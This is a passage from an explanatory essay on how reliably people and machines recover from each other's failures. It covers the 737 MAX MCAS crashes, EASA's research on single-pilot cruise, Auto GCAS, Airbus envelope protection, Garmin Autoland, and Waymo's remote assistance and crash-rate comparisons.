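Yang and Park made a preliminary attempt to measure dependence by having student operators start up a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions, their estimates ranged from 20 to 100 per cent. These estimates are fragile because each rests on only one or two trials in which a student failed at both actions. They may also overstate dependence, since the list includes only pairs with at least one double failure. The experiment concerned one person's successive actions, so it provides little evidence about a second person checking the first.

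Analysts using a newer model from the NRC examine how the first failure changes the situation in which people carry out the later actions. This is more useful to a designer than choosing a level from "low" to "high", because it identifies what connects the two failures.

### The 737 MAX: what Boeing expected of pilots

The Boeing 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. At high angles of attack, the engine housings produced extra lift, so pulling the nose up took less force than regulations required. Boeing therefore added a flight control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle of attack became too high, MCAS pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

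In the original design, MCAS acted only if the aircraft was also pulling a high g-force, and it could move the stabiliser by just 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to slower flight, removed the need for the g-force signal, and let it move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees at a time. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight, so a single faulty sensor could set it off. Pilots could stop it with the electric trim switches on the control column, which also move the stabiliser. But if the false reading continued, MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switches.

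Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the unwanted movement at once, pull back on the column and trim the nose up. If the movement continued, it expected them to carry out a memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes turning off the trim motor with two cutout switches. According to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The committee also found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic.

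Boeing expected pilots to correct an unwanted MCAS activation, so it rated the failure as "major" in normal flight. Aviation regulators expect a major failure, which increases the crew's workload and reduces safety margins, to happen less often than about once in 100,000 flight hours. A "catastrophic" failure, which would probably destroy the aircraft, must happen less often than about once in a billion hours, and no single fault may cause it. The major rating did not require the detailed analysis of causes that would have exposed the reliance on a single sensor, a design that a catastrophic rating would have ruled out.

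Boeing did not use a human error probability in this decision, but including one shows how heavily it relied on pilots. If an unwanted activation happens once in 100,000 hours and every failed recovery destroys the aircraft, pilots must fail in fewer than one in 10,000 activations to keep crashes below one per billion hours. SPAR-H's base error rate for diagnosis alone, under normal conditions, is one in 100, which is 100 times higher.

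Conditions were not normal, because the failed sensor also set off other warnings. The control column shook, as it does before a stall, and alerts showed that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing's test pilots had dealt with unwanted stabiliser movement in simulator tests, but the NTSB found that the tests did not include the false sensor reading that could cause it. The test pilots therefore had one clear problem to solve instead of the several that a crew in service would face, some of which pointed to a different cause. In THERP's terms, the failure and the recovery were highly dependent.

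### Three flights with the same kind of fault

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Denpasar in Indonesia with a newly fitted angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The captain's control column began to shake at take-off, and his airspeed reading disagreed with the first officer's. He worked out that his instruments were wrong and handed control to the first officer. After they raised the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down several times. The captain turned off the trim motor with the cutout switches, and the crew adjusted the stabiliser with a hand wheel for the rest of the flight to Jakarta.

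The crew saved the aircraft from the fault that caused the crash the next day, which shows that the procedure could work. But they reached it only after MCAS had activated several times, which took far longer than four seconds. News reports credited an off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit with helping to identify the problem. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the FAA's agreement, so none of them knew it existed. Afterwards the captain reported that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, but not that the column had shaken or that the crew had used the cutout switches. Mechanics worked on the reported symptoms and returned the aircraft to service with the bad sensor still in place.

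The next morning, a different crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta as Lion Air 610. The captain trimmed the nose back up more than 20 times while the first officer looked for a suitable checklist. The captain then handed control to the first officer, whose trim inputs were too short to keep the nose up. Neither pilot used the cutout switches. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea about 11 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people aboard.

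Boeing and the FAA reminded pilots of the runaway stabiliser procedure, and the MAX kept flying while Boeing worked on new software. In December 2018 the FAA estimated in an internal analysis that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime.

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines 302 began getting a false angle-of-attack reading shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa. This crew did use the cutout switches. But the engines were still at take-off power, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the crew could not turn the hand wheel against the force of the air on the tail. They switched the electric trim back on, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people aboard. Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS. American and French investigators agreed that it played a central part, but argued that the crew could have recovered if they had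 controlled their speed and trimmed more before using the switches.

That criticism may be fair as far as the procedure is concerned, but it does little to support Boeing's hazard rating, which depended on what crews would do rather than what they could have done. Only one of the three crews saved their aircraft. Three flights are too few to estimate *r*, but this result is hard to reconcile with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

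### What the recommendations and rules have changed

In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the FAA to make Boeing reassess every case on the 737 MAX in which a safety assessment had assumed that pilots would respond immediately and correctly, this time considering all the alerts they might face at once. It also asked the FAA to require the same of other airliner manufacturers and to tell foreign regulators about the problem. The NTSB wanted better ways to test assumptions about pilots, developed with help from human factors experts, and rules requiring manufacturers to use them. Finally, it asked for standards for cockpit systems that help crews see which of many alerts matters most, and for airliners to have such systems.

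The MAX was allowed to fly again in the United States in November 2020, after 20 months on the ground. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column. Pilots also have to train for such failures in a simulator. Most of these changes reduce what pilots have to do in the first few seconds of a failure.

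Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including those that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. It also called for safety assessments to use realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond. After December 2022, it barred the FAA from certifying new airliners without a modern alerting system that ranks warnings by urgency. Congress then exempted the two MAX versions still awaiting approval, the MAX 7 and MAX 10. In return, Boeing had to add another way to check the angle of attack and a way to silence false stall warnings, and eventually fit both to the MAX aircraft already in service.

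In August 2024 the FAA issued a rule on system safety assessments, which took effect the following month. It makes the requirements more consistent across an aircraft's systems and limits hidden faults that would leave the aircraft one failure away from catastrophe. It does not set a response time for pilots, so manufacturers still have to choose one and persuade the FAA that it is realistic.

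## Do training, better displays or a second person make the fallback reliable?

A safety assessment that assumes realistic pilot responses will sometimes show that the human fallback is too weak. The company can then require less of the person, as Boeing did when it limited MCAS, or try to raise *r*, the share of dangerous failures that the person recovers from. Training, displays and colleagues help with different steps of a recovery, so a remedy that would have prevented one accident may not have helped in another.

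### Crew resource management

On 28 December 1978, a United Airlines DC-8 circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while its captain dealt with a landing-gear problem. The other crew members knew that fuel was running low but did not warn him forcefully enough. The plane ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people.

Airlines responded to accidents like this with crew resource management (CRM), which trains captains to ask for information, junior crew members to speak up, and crews to divide the work in an emergency. United began its programme in 1981, and Alfred Haynes later gave the training much of the credit for what his crew achieved on United 232. CRM mainly helps with noticing, diagnosing and deciding, the steps where a colleague may know something the person in charge does not. It helps less when everyone is equally confused, as on Air France 447.

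Paul O'Connor and colleagues' 2008 meta-analysis of 16 evaluations of CRM training found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge. Showing that CRM prevents accidents is much harder, because accidents are too rare for most studies to measure. Wiegmann and Shappell's finding on poor coordination does not settle the question, since it concerns only a share of accidents.

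Better evidence on outcomes comes from surgery, where deaths are common enough for their rates to be compared. Julia Neily and colleagues (2010) studied team training based on CRM in American veterans' hospitals. Annual surgical mortality fell by 18 per cent in the 74 hospitals with the training and by 7 per cent in 34 that had not yet had it. The hospitals were not assigned at random, and surgeons are not a fallback for an automated system, so the result shows at most that this kind of training can save lives in surgery.

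CRM also depends on the other person listening. The second pilot on TransAsia 235 asked for a cross-check, as the training teaches, and his colleague ignored him.

### Practising surprise

Casner suspected that routine training teaches pilots to respond to emergencies but not to recognise them. If so, trainers could stop telling pilots what is coming. In 2018, Annemarie Landman and colleagues had 20 airline pilots practise handling control problems in a simulator, half with unpredictable and varied problems and half with predictable ones. The first group was better at applying what it had learned to a new and surprising problem. The experiment supports changing the order and content of simulator sessions, which costs little. But it was small, and the test came soon after the practice, whereas an airline pilot may go for years before needing the training.

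In 2020 Landman and colleagues tested a four-step routine for startled pilots: calm down, observe, outline the problem, then lead. Pilots liked it, and those who had learned it made better decisions later in the scenarios. But they tended to do worse on problems that needed immediate action, apparently because the routine itself took attention. A routine like this suits failures that leave time to think. If the nose is dropping, the pilot has to deal with that before starting the routine.

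### Displays that show what the automation is doing

Displays can help people notice and diagnose a failure. The operator of the leaking tank would find the leak sooner if the screen showed the inlet's current position, 80 per cent, next to its usual 40 per cent. Researchers call automation "transparent" if its displays give people this kind of situation awareness.

Displaying information does not ensure that people notice or understand it. Airliners already show the current mode of the autopilot and autothrottle in small letters at the top of the main display, and the crew of Asiana 214 had such a display. Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens recorded the eye movements of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator and reported in 2007 that the pilots often failed to check a mode they had selected or to notice one that changed by itself. Sometimes the pilots looked at the letters without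 working out what they implied.

In a 1999 experiment by Aaron Sklar and Sarter, pilots who felt a vibration on the wrist when a mode changed unexpectedly detected more of the changes, and did so faster, than pilots who had only a visual signal. The vibration did not interfere with their other visual tasks. But it signals only that something has changed, so the pilot still has to find out what the change means.

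Koen van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments on transparency in 2022 and found promising effects on situation awareness and performance, generally without extra workload. But people may watch less when they have a better display. Tove Helldin and colleagues (2013) had 59 people ride in a simulated self-driving car in snow, some of them with a display of how well the car was coping. Those with the display took over faster when they had to, but also spent more time looking away from the road. Looking away more is sensible if the display is reliable. If the automation doesn't detect its own failure, as on Qantas 72, the display will show that all is well while the person looks elsewhere.

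### Handing work back at intervals

Adaptive automation changes how much it does during a task. It may return a job to the person at set times, or when measurements suggest that the person is bored or overloaded. This is meant to preserve the understanding that people lose when they only watch. The best evidence for it is the 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, in which ten minutes of manual control improved people's later monitoring.

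Each time adaptive automation returns a task, the person has to take over, with the usual risks. In a 1992 experiment with a simulated cockpit, James Ballas and colleagues found that people responded more slowly just after they resumed a task from the automation. If the system returns tasks on a schedule, some of these slow periods will come at bad moments. A system that responds to workload avoids this by taking tasks away when the person is busy and returning them when things are quiet, but then the person practises only the easy part of the job. The person also has to keep track of who is doing what, which creates new chances for mode errors. Adaptive automation is therefore most attractive for tasks where a slow first minute after a handover does no harm.

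### What a second pilot catches

Airlines rely most heavily on a much older remedy, a second pilot. The second pilot can help with every step of a recovery, and can take over completely if the first collapses. The benefit depends partly on whether the two would make the same mistakes, a dependence that THERP is meant to account for.

Pilots appear to miss many of each other's errors. In 1994 the NTSB reviewed 37 major accidents involving crew errors at US airlines and found that inadequate monitoring or challenging by a colleague had played a part in 31. A high share is expected among accidents, because errors that a colleague catches rarely lead to one. Key Dismukes and Ben Berman avoided this selection effect by riding along on 60 ordinary flights. They recorded 899 departures from procedure, most of them minor, and crews caught fewer than one in five.

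NASA and the FAA tested the value of a second pilot more directly by removing one, in a simulator study that Randall Bailey and colleagues published in 2017. Pilots flying alone had a significantly higher workload than two-pilot crews, and rated safety and their own performance as significantly worse. The second pilot therefore clearly increased the margin of safety, but the pilots flying alone still overcame every failure the researchers gave them.

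### The proposal to let one pilot sleep

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), in which one pilot of a two-person crew would sleep during the cruise while the other flew alone. EU rules require two pilots at the controls of any jet airliner, so airlines put extra pilots on long flights to let people rest. The manufacturers argue that cockpits are already highly automated and that further systems, procedures and training could make up for the absent pilot. Single-pilot operations, with one pilot from take-off to landing, might follow later.

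The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research into whether this could be as safe as flying with two pilots. The main contractors were the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) and the German Aerospace Centre (DLR). *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) brings together the project's literature reviews, industry interviews, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments.

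A limited version of eMCO already exists. Under EASA's guidance on "controlled rest", one pilot may nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes while the other flies, and then has 20 minutes to wake up properly. The manufacturers' solo segments would last 120 to 150 minutes. The autopilot would have to stay on throughout, and the lone pilot would wake the other if a serious failure occurred or the workload became too high.

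Rutten and colleagues began with a framework that describes how two pilots handle different situations today. It groups these situations under four tasks: coordinating the flight, controlling the aircraft's movement, managing its path, and dealing with contingencies such as fire, a fuel leak or a sick passenger. For each situation, they asked what the second pilot contributes and what would replace that contribution. If an engine failed, for instance, a lone pilot would have to identify which one with nobody to check the answer, so a system or procedure would have to check it for the flight to be as safe as with two pilots.

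Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, often could not judge what would replace the second pilot because manufacturers had not supplied details. The missing details included how systems would brief a returning pilot and detect an incapacitated one. In a 2022 presentation, Airbus listed seven design aims, including simpler cockpit interaction, better support during failures and a way for the lone pilot to take a safe toilet break. According to the report, manufacturers did not explain how they would achieve these aims.

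### Nine crews and an absent captain

*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) tested the proposal with nine two-pilot crews in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. Each crew flew two scenarios, for 18 runs in total. The captain left the cockpit to "rest" in a briefing room or coffee bar, and the first officer flew alone until he called the captain back. The captain returned about two minutes later, but was supposed to wait until 15 minutes after waking before acting or joining in decisions. The wait allowed for sleep inertia, the grogginess and poor thinking that follow waking.

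In the first scenario, a passenger fell ill, seemed to recover, and then had a heart attack. Four of the nine first officers called the captain after the first or second report from the cabin. The other five waited until the last report, when they had to divert. Those who called early tended to have less work to do, but some participants said they would probably have waited longer in real life because waking the captain disrupts the rest schedule.

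In the second scenario, one hydraulic system failed before the captain came back and another failed as he sat down. All nine first officers called for help within about three minutes of the first warning. They rated the mental demand of working alone at a median of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 3.0 in the medical scenario, and two rated it 10. The median fell only to 6.8 once the captain was back at work.

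In 8 of the 18 runs, the first officer chose where to divert without waiting for the captain to return and complete the recovery period. Crews later changed four of these eight choices. One first officer headed for Lisbon without noticing that strong winds had closed the airport, and the pilots found the error when they reviewed the decision together. In another crew, the captain initially chose Lisbon after returning and overlooked a published notice about it. A structured review by both pilots seems to have helped more than having a captain make the choice.

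The recovery period did not work as a remedy. The captains broke the 15-minute rule in 11 of the 18 runs, for example by entering data or joining in decisions. They had not been asleep, so they had less reason to obey it than a groggy pilot would. But several pilots thought a fixed wait was unrealistic in an emergency, especially for the captain, who is responsible for the flight. The rule also caused delay. One first officer with a double hydraulic failure kept flying towards Iceland, farther from the other available airports, while he waited until the captain was allowed to help.

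The captains rated their situation awareness on returning at least as highly as the first officers had rated theirs. Many said the aircraft's status pages made it easy to catch up. People can be wrong about how much they understand, but this is some evidence that good displays make being away less of a problem. The aircraft had diagnosed these failures correctly, though, and some crews expected vaguer failures to be harder.

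Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch acknowledge that nine crews are too few to estimate how often any of this would happen. Every run also included a solo segment, so the experiment can't show how many of the eight diversion choices two pilots would have got right at once.

### Waking a pilot for an engine fire

A second experiment, reported in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6* (Rutten, Fischer and colleagues, 2025), tested what happens when the resting pilot really has been asleep. Earlier research suggests that sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes. The researchers had planned to test ten crews twice each in an Airbus A320 simulator, but after ten months of recruiting they had five crews (ten pilots), who came once each. The pilots arrived at 3 a.m. after an average of less than four hours' sleep.

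The captain flew alone while the first officer slept in the cockpit seat. For three crews, air traffic control announced after 67 minutes that the destination had closed, so the captain had to wake the first officer, and an engine caught fire three minutes later. The other two crews completed the full 150 minutes, including 20 minutes for the first officer to wake up, and had the same fire 40 minutes afterwards. The average times from the fire warning were:

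| Action | First officer just woken (3 crews) | First officer long awake (2 crews) |
|---|---|---|
| Engine thrust to idle | 0.5 min | 0.9 min |
| Fire button pushed | 1.0 min | 0.9 min |
| First extinguisher released | 1.2 min | 1.0 min |
| Second extinguisher released | 2.0 min | 1.8 min |
| Fire warning cleared | 6.1 min | 2.3 min |

Rutten and colleagues concluded that sleep inertia had not slowed the crews' actions. Most of the difference in the last row comes from one crew that took 11 minutes, and clearing the warning is not urgent. But one of the three woken first officers judged himself unfit to act, so his captain did both jobs and checked his own work. Speed is also a weak test, since sleep inertia generally affects accuracy more.

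The conditions were fairly favorable to the sleepers. The two whose sleep the researchers could record had slept for about 38 minutes and woke from light sleep in the morning. Waking from deep sleep in the middle of the night would probably be worse. The experiment had five crews and no statistical tests, so it can't rule out a serious effect, and finding none is weak evidence against the earlier literature.

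Fatigue in the pilot who stays awake may be the bigger problem. Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several pilots believed they had briefly nodded off. The pilots had slept badly beforehand and could not have coffee or food, and the study had no comparison crew with both pilots awake. Even so, the result raises concerns about relying on a tired, bored pilot to wake a groggy colleague.

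### When the lone pilot collapses

If the lone pilot becomes incapacitated, nobody in the cockpit is awake to notice. In current crews, the other pilot usually notices. In a 1971 simulation, colleagues took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to detect a subtle incapacitation, and averaged 90 seconds. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but the average wait for the next check would be seven and a half minutes if the pilot were equally likely to collapse at any moment. Cargo flights have no cabin crew.

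Cameras can track a pilot's eyelids, and software can look for illogical inputs or require the pilot to press a button periodically. Rutten et al. found no instrument that could detect every form of incapacitation as well as a colleague does. Software that looks for illogical inputs has few to check during cruise, when the pilot may do nothing for long periods. Designers could add more sensors, but pilots are unlikely to accept intrusive ones.

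Rutten and colleagues' companion assessment of full single-pilot flight cites American records from 1980 to 1989. Pilots became incapacitated on 51 scheduled airline flights, and the other pilot landed safely every time. On charter and other on-demand flights there were 32 cases and 32 deaths, all in aircraft flown by one pilot. These figures exaggerate the contrast if lone pilots who recovered went unrecorded, and the aircraft had less automation than a modern airliner, but 51 safe landings out of 51 are still strong evidence for having a second pilot.

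Milder impairment is much more common. In the project's survey, pilots noticed subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, or once or twice a year for someone who flies 800 hours annually. The survey did not define the term, and many answers probably describe tiredness. Drowsiness matters more when a pilot flies alone, because no alert colleague is there to take over.

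Some problems are unrelated to illness. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people typically have 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, and it is unclear whether a sleeping pilot could wake and put on a mask in time. Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between toilet visits on average, which is less than a 150-minute segment. A pilot who intended harm, like the co-pilot of Germanwings 9525, would have hours alone instead of minutes.

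Cross-checking was the other main gap. An aircraft system could make some predictable checks, such as whether a selected runway is long enough. But nobody has yet found a system or procedure that replaces a colleague's check on every decision. A lone pilot who checks their own work may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error.

### What EASA concluded

EASA says on its project page that, within the limits of the research and with current cockpit design as the reference, equivalent safety between eMCO and two-pilot operations "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". The manufacturers had to show that their proposal was as safe as current practice, and neither the evidence nor the details of the planned systems were good enough to do so. EASA did not find that such flights are unsafe. An aircraft with a working incapacitation detector and a good automatic cross-check might pass the same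 assessment.

Airbus presented solo cruise flight as an ambition that new aircraft systems would make possible, so a conclusion about current cockpits does not refute its case. Pilots' unions, by contrast, believe that equipment cannot replace the second pilot. The Air Line Pilots Association, the largest pilots' union in North America, argued in a 2019 white paper that the risks of single-pilot flight far outweigh its benefits. Both sides have an interest in the answer, since manufacturers could sell aircraft that need fewer pilots and unions represent the pilots. However, the savings are uncertain. Rutten, Zon and Roelen expected none unless regulators also changed the limits on pilots' duty hours, and found no sign that regulators would.

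In June 2025 the trade press reported the outcome as a pause, for example in Gilbert's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations*. EASA has redirected the work more than stopped it. In June 2026 EASA still gave the same conclusion on its website, and said that its rulemaking would concentrate on advanced cockpit technology in aircraft with two pilots. It might consider new ways of operating later, if a "Smart Cockpit" that monitors pilots' alertness and reduces their workload first proves its benefit in those aircraft. EASA also still listed a rulemaking task to allow solo cruise flight at a level of safety at least equal to today's.

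## Is a system safer when the machine is the fallback?

If a pilot collapsed while flying the cruise alone, nobody could take over the aircraft until a colleague woke up. Engineers have already built automation for some failures of this kind. It leaves a person in control, and takes over if that person stops responding or is about to crash.

The formula *f* × (1 − *r*) + *e* still applies with the roles reversed. Now *f* is the rate of dangerous human failures, *r* is the share of them that the machine recovers from, and *e* is the rate of accidents the machine introduces. The two 737 MAX crashes show how serious those accidents can be.

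### Pulling a fighter jet away from the ground

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have blacked out in a hard turn, lost track of which way is up, or concentrated too long on a target. According to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, 75 per cent of F-16 deaths occur when an intact aircraft hits the ground. The laboratory and Lockheed Martin developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to prevent these crashes. F-16s have had it since 2014 and F-35s since 2019.

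Auto GCAS finds the aircraft's position by GPS and looks up the surrounding ground in a digital terrain map. It repeatedly calculates whether the aircraft would clear the ground if it immediately rolled upright and pulled up at about 5 g, or five times the force of gravity. The system does nothing while that recovery would clear the ground comfortably, and acts only at what AFRL calls the last instant.

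Suppose an F-16 is diving at 45 degrees and 250 metres per second (about 490 knots). Pulling out at 5 g takes roughly 470 metres of height, and the aircraft loses another 180 metres for each second of delay. At 1,000 metres above flat ground, the system can wait about three seconds before taking control from the pilot, less a safety margin and the time needed to roll the aircraft upright.

The system waits this long because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose. According to Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's combat aircraft, one of the design rules is that the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. The designers ranked doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way above preventing collisions. A system that kept interrupting normal flying would be dangerous, and pilots would want to switch it off.

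An automatic recovery can also start later than a warning. A warning that gave the pilot three seconds to react would have to sound about 530 metres higher in the example, where many pilots would be about to pull out anyway. A machine that needs no reaction time can therefore avoid many of the false alarms that make people ignore warnings.

AFRL credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, probably because it is more recent. Both organisations helped build the system, but the rescues are fairly convincing. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes a pilot from an allied country who lost consciousness in an F-16 during training. Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and recovered it, which he could not have done himself. A pilot who was awake but reacted late might just have escaped without the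 system, since an F-16 can pull up to 9 g.

AFRL also claims that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these crashes. If that is right, it could prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 deaths. It can't help an aircraft whose engine or controls have failed.

### Limits the pilot cannot exceed

Airbus uses a machine fallback that works continuously, called flight envelope protection. On the A320, which entered service in 1988, and on later Airbus airliners, the pilot's stick sends commands to computers, which block any command that would take the aircraft outside set limits. On the A320 these limits include 67 degrees of bank, 30 degrees nose up and, with the flaps retracted, 2.5 g. If the pilot pulls the stick fully back, the computers hold the wing just short of a stall.

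A machine fallback helped on US Airways 1549, the A320 that lost thrust in both engines after hitting geese in January 2009 and landed on the Hudson River with no deaths. The captain started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail. The NTSB concluded that this improved the outcome by keeping the electrical supply and the automatic flight protections working, including the one against stalling.

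Boeing chose differently on the 777, where the computers resist a pilot who approaches a limit, but the pilot can override them by pulling harder. Defenders of Boeing's approach cite China Airlines 006, a 747 that fell about 30,000 feet in 1985. Its crew pulled out of the dive at around 5 g, which damaged the aircraft. The argument for Airbus is that a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain can pull fully back immediately, without having to judge how much the aircraft can withstand. Emergencies that call for quick, full use of the controls are probably more common than those that call for exceeding the aircraft's limits, but neither company can rule out either kind.

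Envelope protection depends on its sensors. On Qantas 72 it helped push the nose down in response to false data, and the pilots of Air France 447 lost the protection when their speed readings disagreed.

People can also rely too much on a machine fallback, much as a complacent designer relies too much on an operator. In November 2008, the crew of an A320 on a test flight near Perpignan, France, slowed down to check that the stall protection worked, at about 3,000 feet, much lower than the check required. Water had frozen in two of the three angle-of-attack sensors and jammed them, so the protection didn't act. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing all seven people aboard.

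### Following collision warnings automatically

TCAS normally relies on pilots to carry out its instructions, traditionally by switching off the autopilot and flying the manoeuvre by hand. It uses another aircraft's distance and closing speed to work out when the two will be closest, and usually tells the crews to climb or descend 15 to 35 seconds before then. Its calculations assume that pilots respond to the first instruction within about 5 seconds.

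Airbus introduced an autopilot that follows TCAS instructions itself, starting with the A380 in 2009. It responds promptly and does not climb or descend more steeply than necessary, as a startled pilot may. It also makes crews less likely to obey a controller instead of TCAS, as one crew did over Überlingen, although pilots can still disconnect it. It is hard to say how many collisions it has prevented, since most aircraft that receive these instructions would have missed each other anyway.

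Responding automatically to instructions from TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, cannot help when TCAS gives none. Below about 1,000 feet, it stops instructing crews to climb or descend, partly because the ground leaves little room to manoeuvre. In January 2025 an airliner approaching Washington's Reagan airport collided with an army helicopter at about 300 feet, and 67 people died. The airliner's TCAS had alerted the pilots to nearby traffic, but the plane was too low for the system to give an instruction.

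### Landing without the pilot

Garmin's Autoland, an emergency system for small aircraft, takes over for the rest of the flight. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start itself if the pilot stops responding. It chooses a runway based on weather, fuel and terrain, announces its plans by radio, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine. King Air Magazine reports that regulators first certified it in 2020 and that over 1,700 aircraft now have it.

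Autoland's first reported use in a real emergency was on 20 December 2025, in a Beechcraft King Air B200 flying from Aspen to an airport near Denver. Two pilots were aboard and neither was incapacitated, according to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025). Denver7, a local television station, had at first reported that the pilot was incapacitated. The mistake is understandable, because the system's automatic radio message announced a pilot incapacitation, the situation Autoland was designed for.

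Gate Checked's *Garmin System Autolands King Air Following Pressurization Issue* (2025) relays the operator's account. The cabin suddenly lost pressure as the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet, and the pilots put on their oxygen masks. An emergency descent mode started automatically, and the pilots let Autoland continue to the runway.

This shows that Autoland can complete a landing during a real emergency. It is weaker evidence that Autoland rescued anyone, because two conscious pilots were watching and could probably have landed the aircraft themselves. If they had lost consciousness, Autoland would have been their only means of landing. It can activate when a pilot stops responding, without having to diagnose a heart attack or a lack of oxygen. But it needs an aircraft that can still fly and a suitable runway within reach.

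### Driverless cars and their remote staff

A driverless taxi or lorry has nobody at the wheel to take over, unlike the partly automated cars whose drivers must respond within seconds. If its software cannot continue, it has to reach a "minimal risk condition", usually by pulling over. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, says that if remote staff do not answer one of Aurora's driverless lorries, it will make a safe manoeuvre such as leaving the motorway.

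Waymo runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) describes the role of its remote staff. When a car's software meets something ambiguous, it sends them a question, and they may answer it or suggest a path around an obstacle. The car can reject the advice. The staff do not drive the cars or watch particular ones continuously. In February 2026, about 70 of them were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43.

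Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in a letter that its software resolves most requests for help before a person answers. A few trained staff can also remotely move a stopped car at 2 miles per hour from the lane of a fast road onto the shoulder, though they had done so only in training when Waymo wrote the letter. If the connection fails, the car is supposed to keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over.

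Companies differ in how much control they give remote staff. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, an investigation of seven companies by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that Tesla's staff could drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. All seven companies refused to say how often their staff intervened, so outsiders cannot tell how much the cars depend on people.

Remote advice can introduce errors too. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus and asked remote staff whether the bus had active signals. The NTSB reports that an agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles also passed the bus. The software was supposed to reject unsafe advice, but it followed the agent's wrong answer.

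The software had also made mistakes around school buses. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo had recalled its cars in December after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes. Asking a person was therefore a reasonable precaution, but in this case it led a car that had correctly stopped to pass the bus illegally.

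### Are driverless cars safer than human drivers?

Waymo publishes a comparison of its crash rates with those of human drivers. By June 2026, it covered 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver in five American urban areas. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a rate 82 per cent lower. Their rate of crashes with a serious injury or death was 95 per cent lower. By these figures, Waymo had about 3 such crashes, and human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance.

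The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault. The size of the reduction varies with the type of crash:

| Crashes with any injury | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle behind another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
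| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

The smaller reduction when one vehicle is behind another makes sense, because a car can do little about a driver who runs into the back of it.

Waymo calculated the human crash rates from police reports and traffic estimates for the places where it operates. It excluded motorways and gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raised the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would be smaller but still about 74 per cent.

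The human drivers in the comparison include drunk and exhausted ones, and many drive older cars. A sober driver in a new car with automatic braking would be harder to beat. Waymo also could not adjust for the time of day. At the overall American rate, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over this distance, which is too few for a firm comparison.

Waymo did the analysis itself, although it publishes the data so that others can repeat it. In 2025, its researchers published a peer-reviewed version covering 56.7 million miles. That version found 92 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Hawkins, a transport journalist, reported on the figures when they covered 170 million miles and noted that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete.

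The difference is too large for any of these objections to explain easily, at least for injuries on city streets in good weather. But the figures cover the whole service, including its remote staff, so they can't show how well the cars would do without help. They also count only crashes, so they leave out cases such as a car blocking an ambulance without touching it.

### The San Francisco power cut

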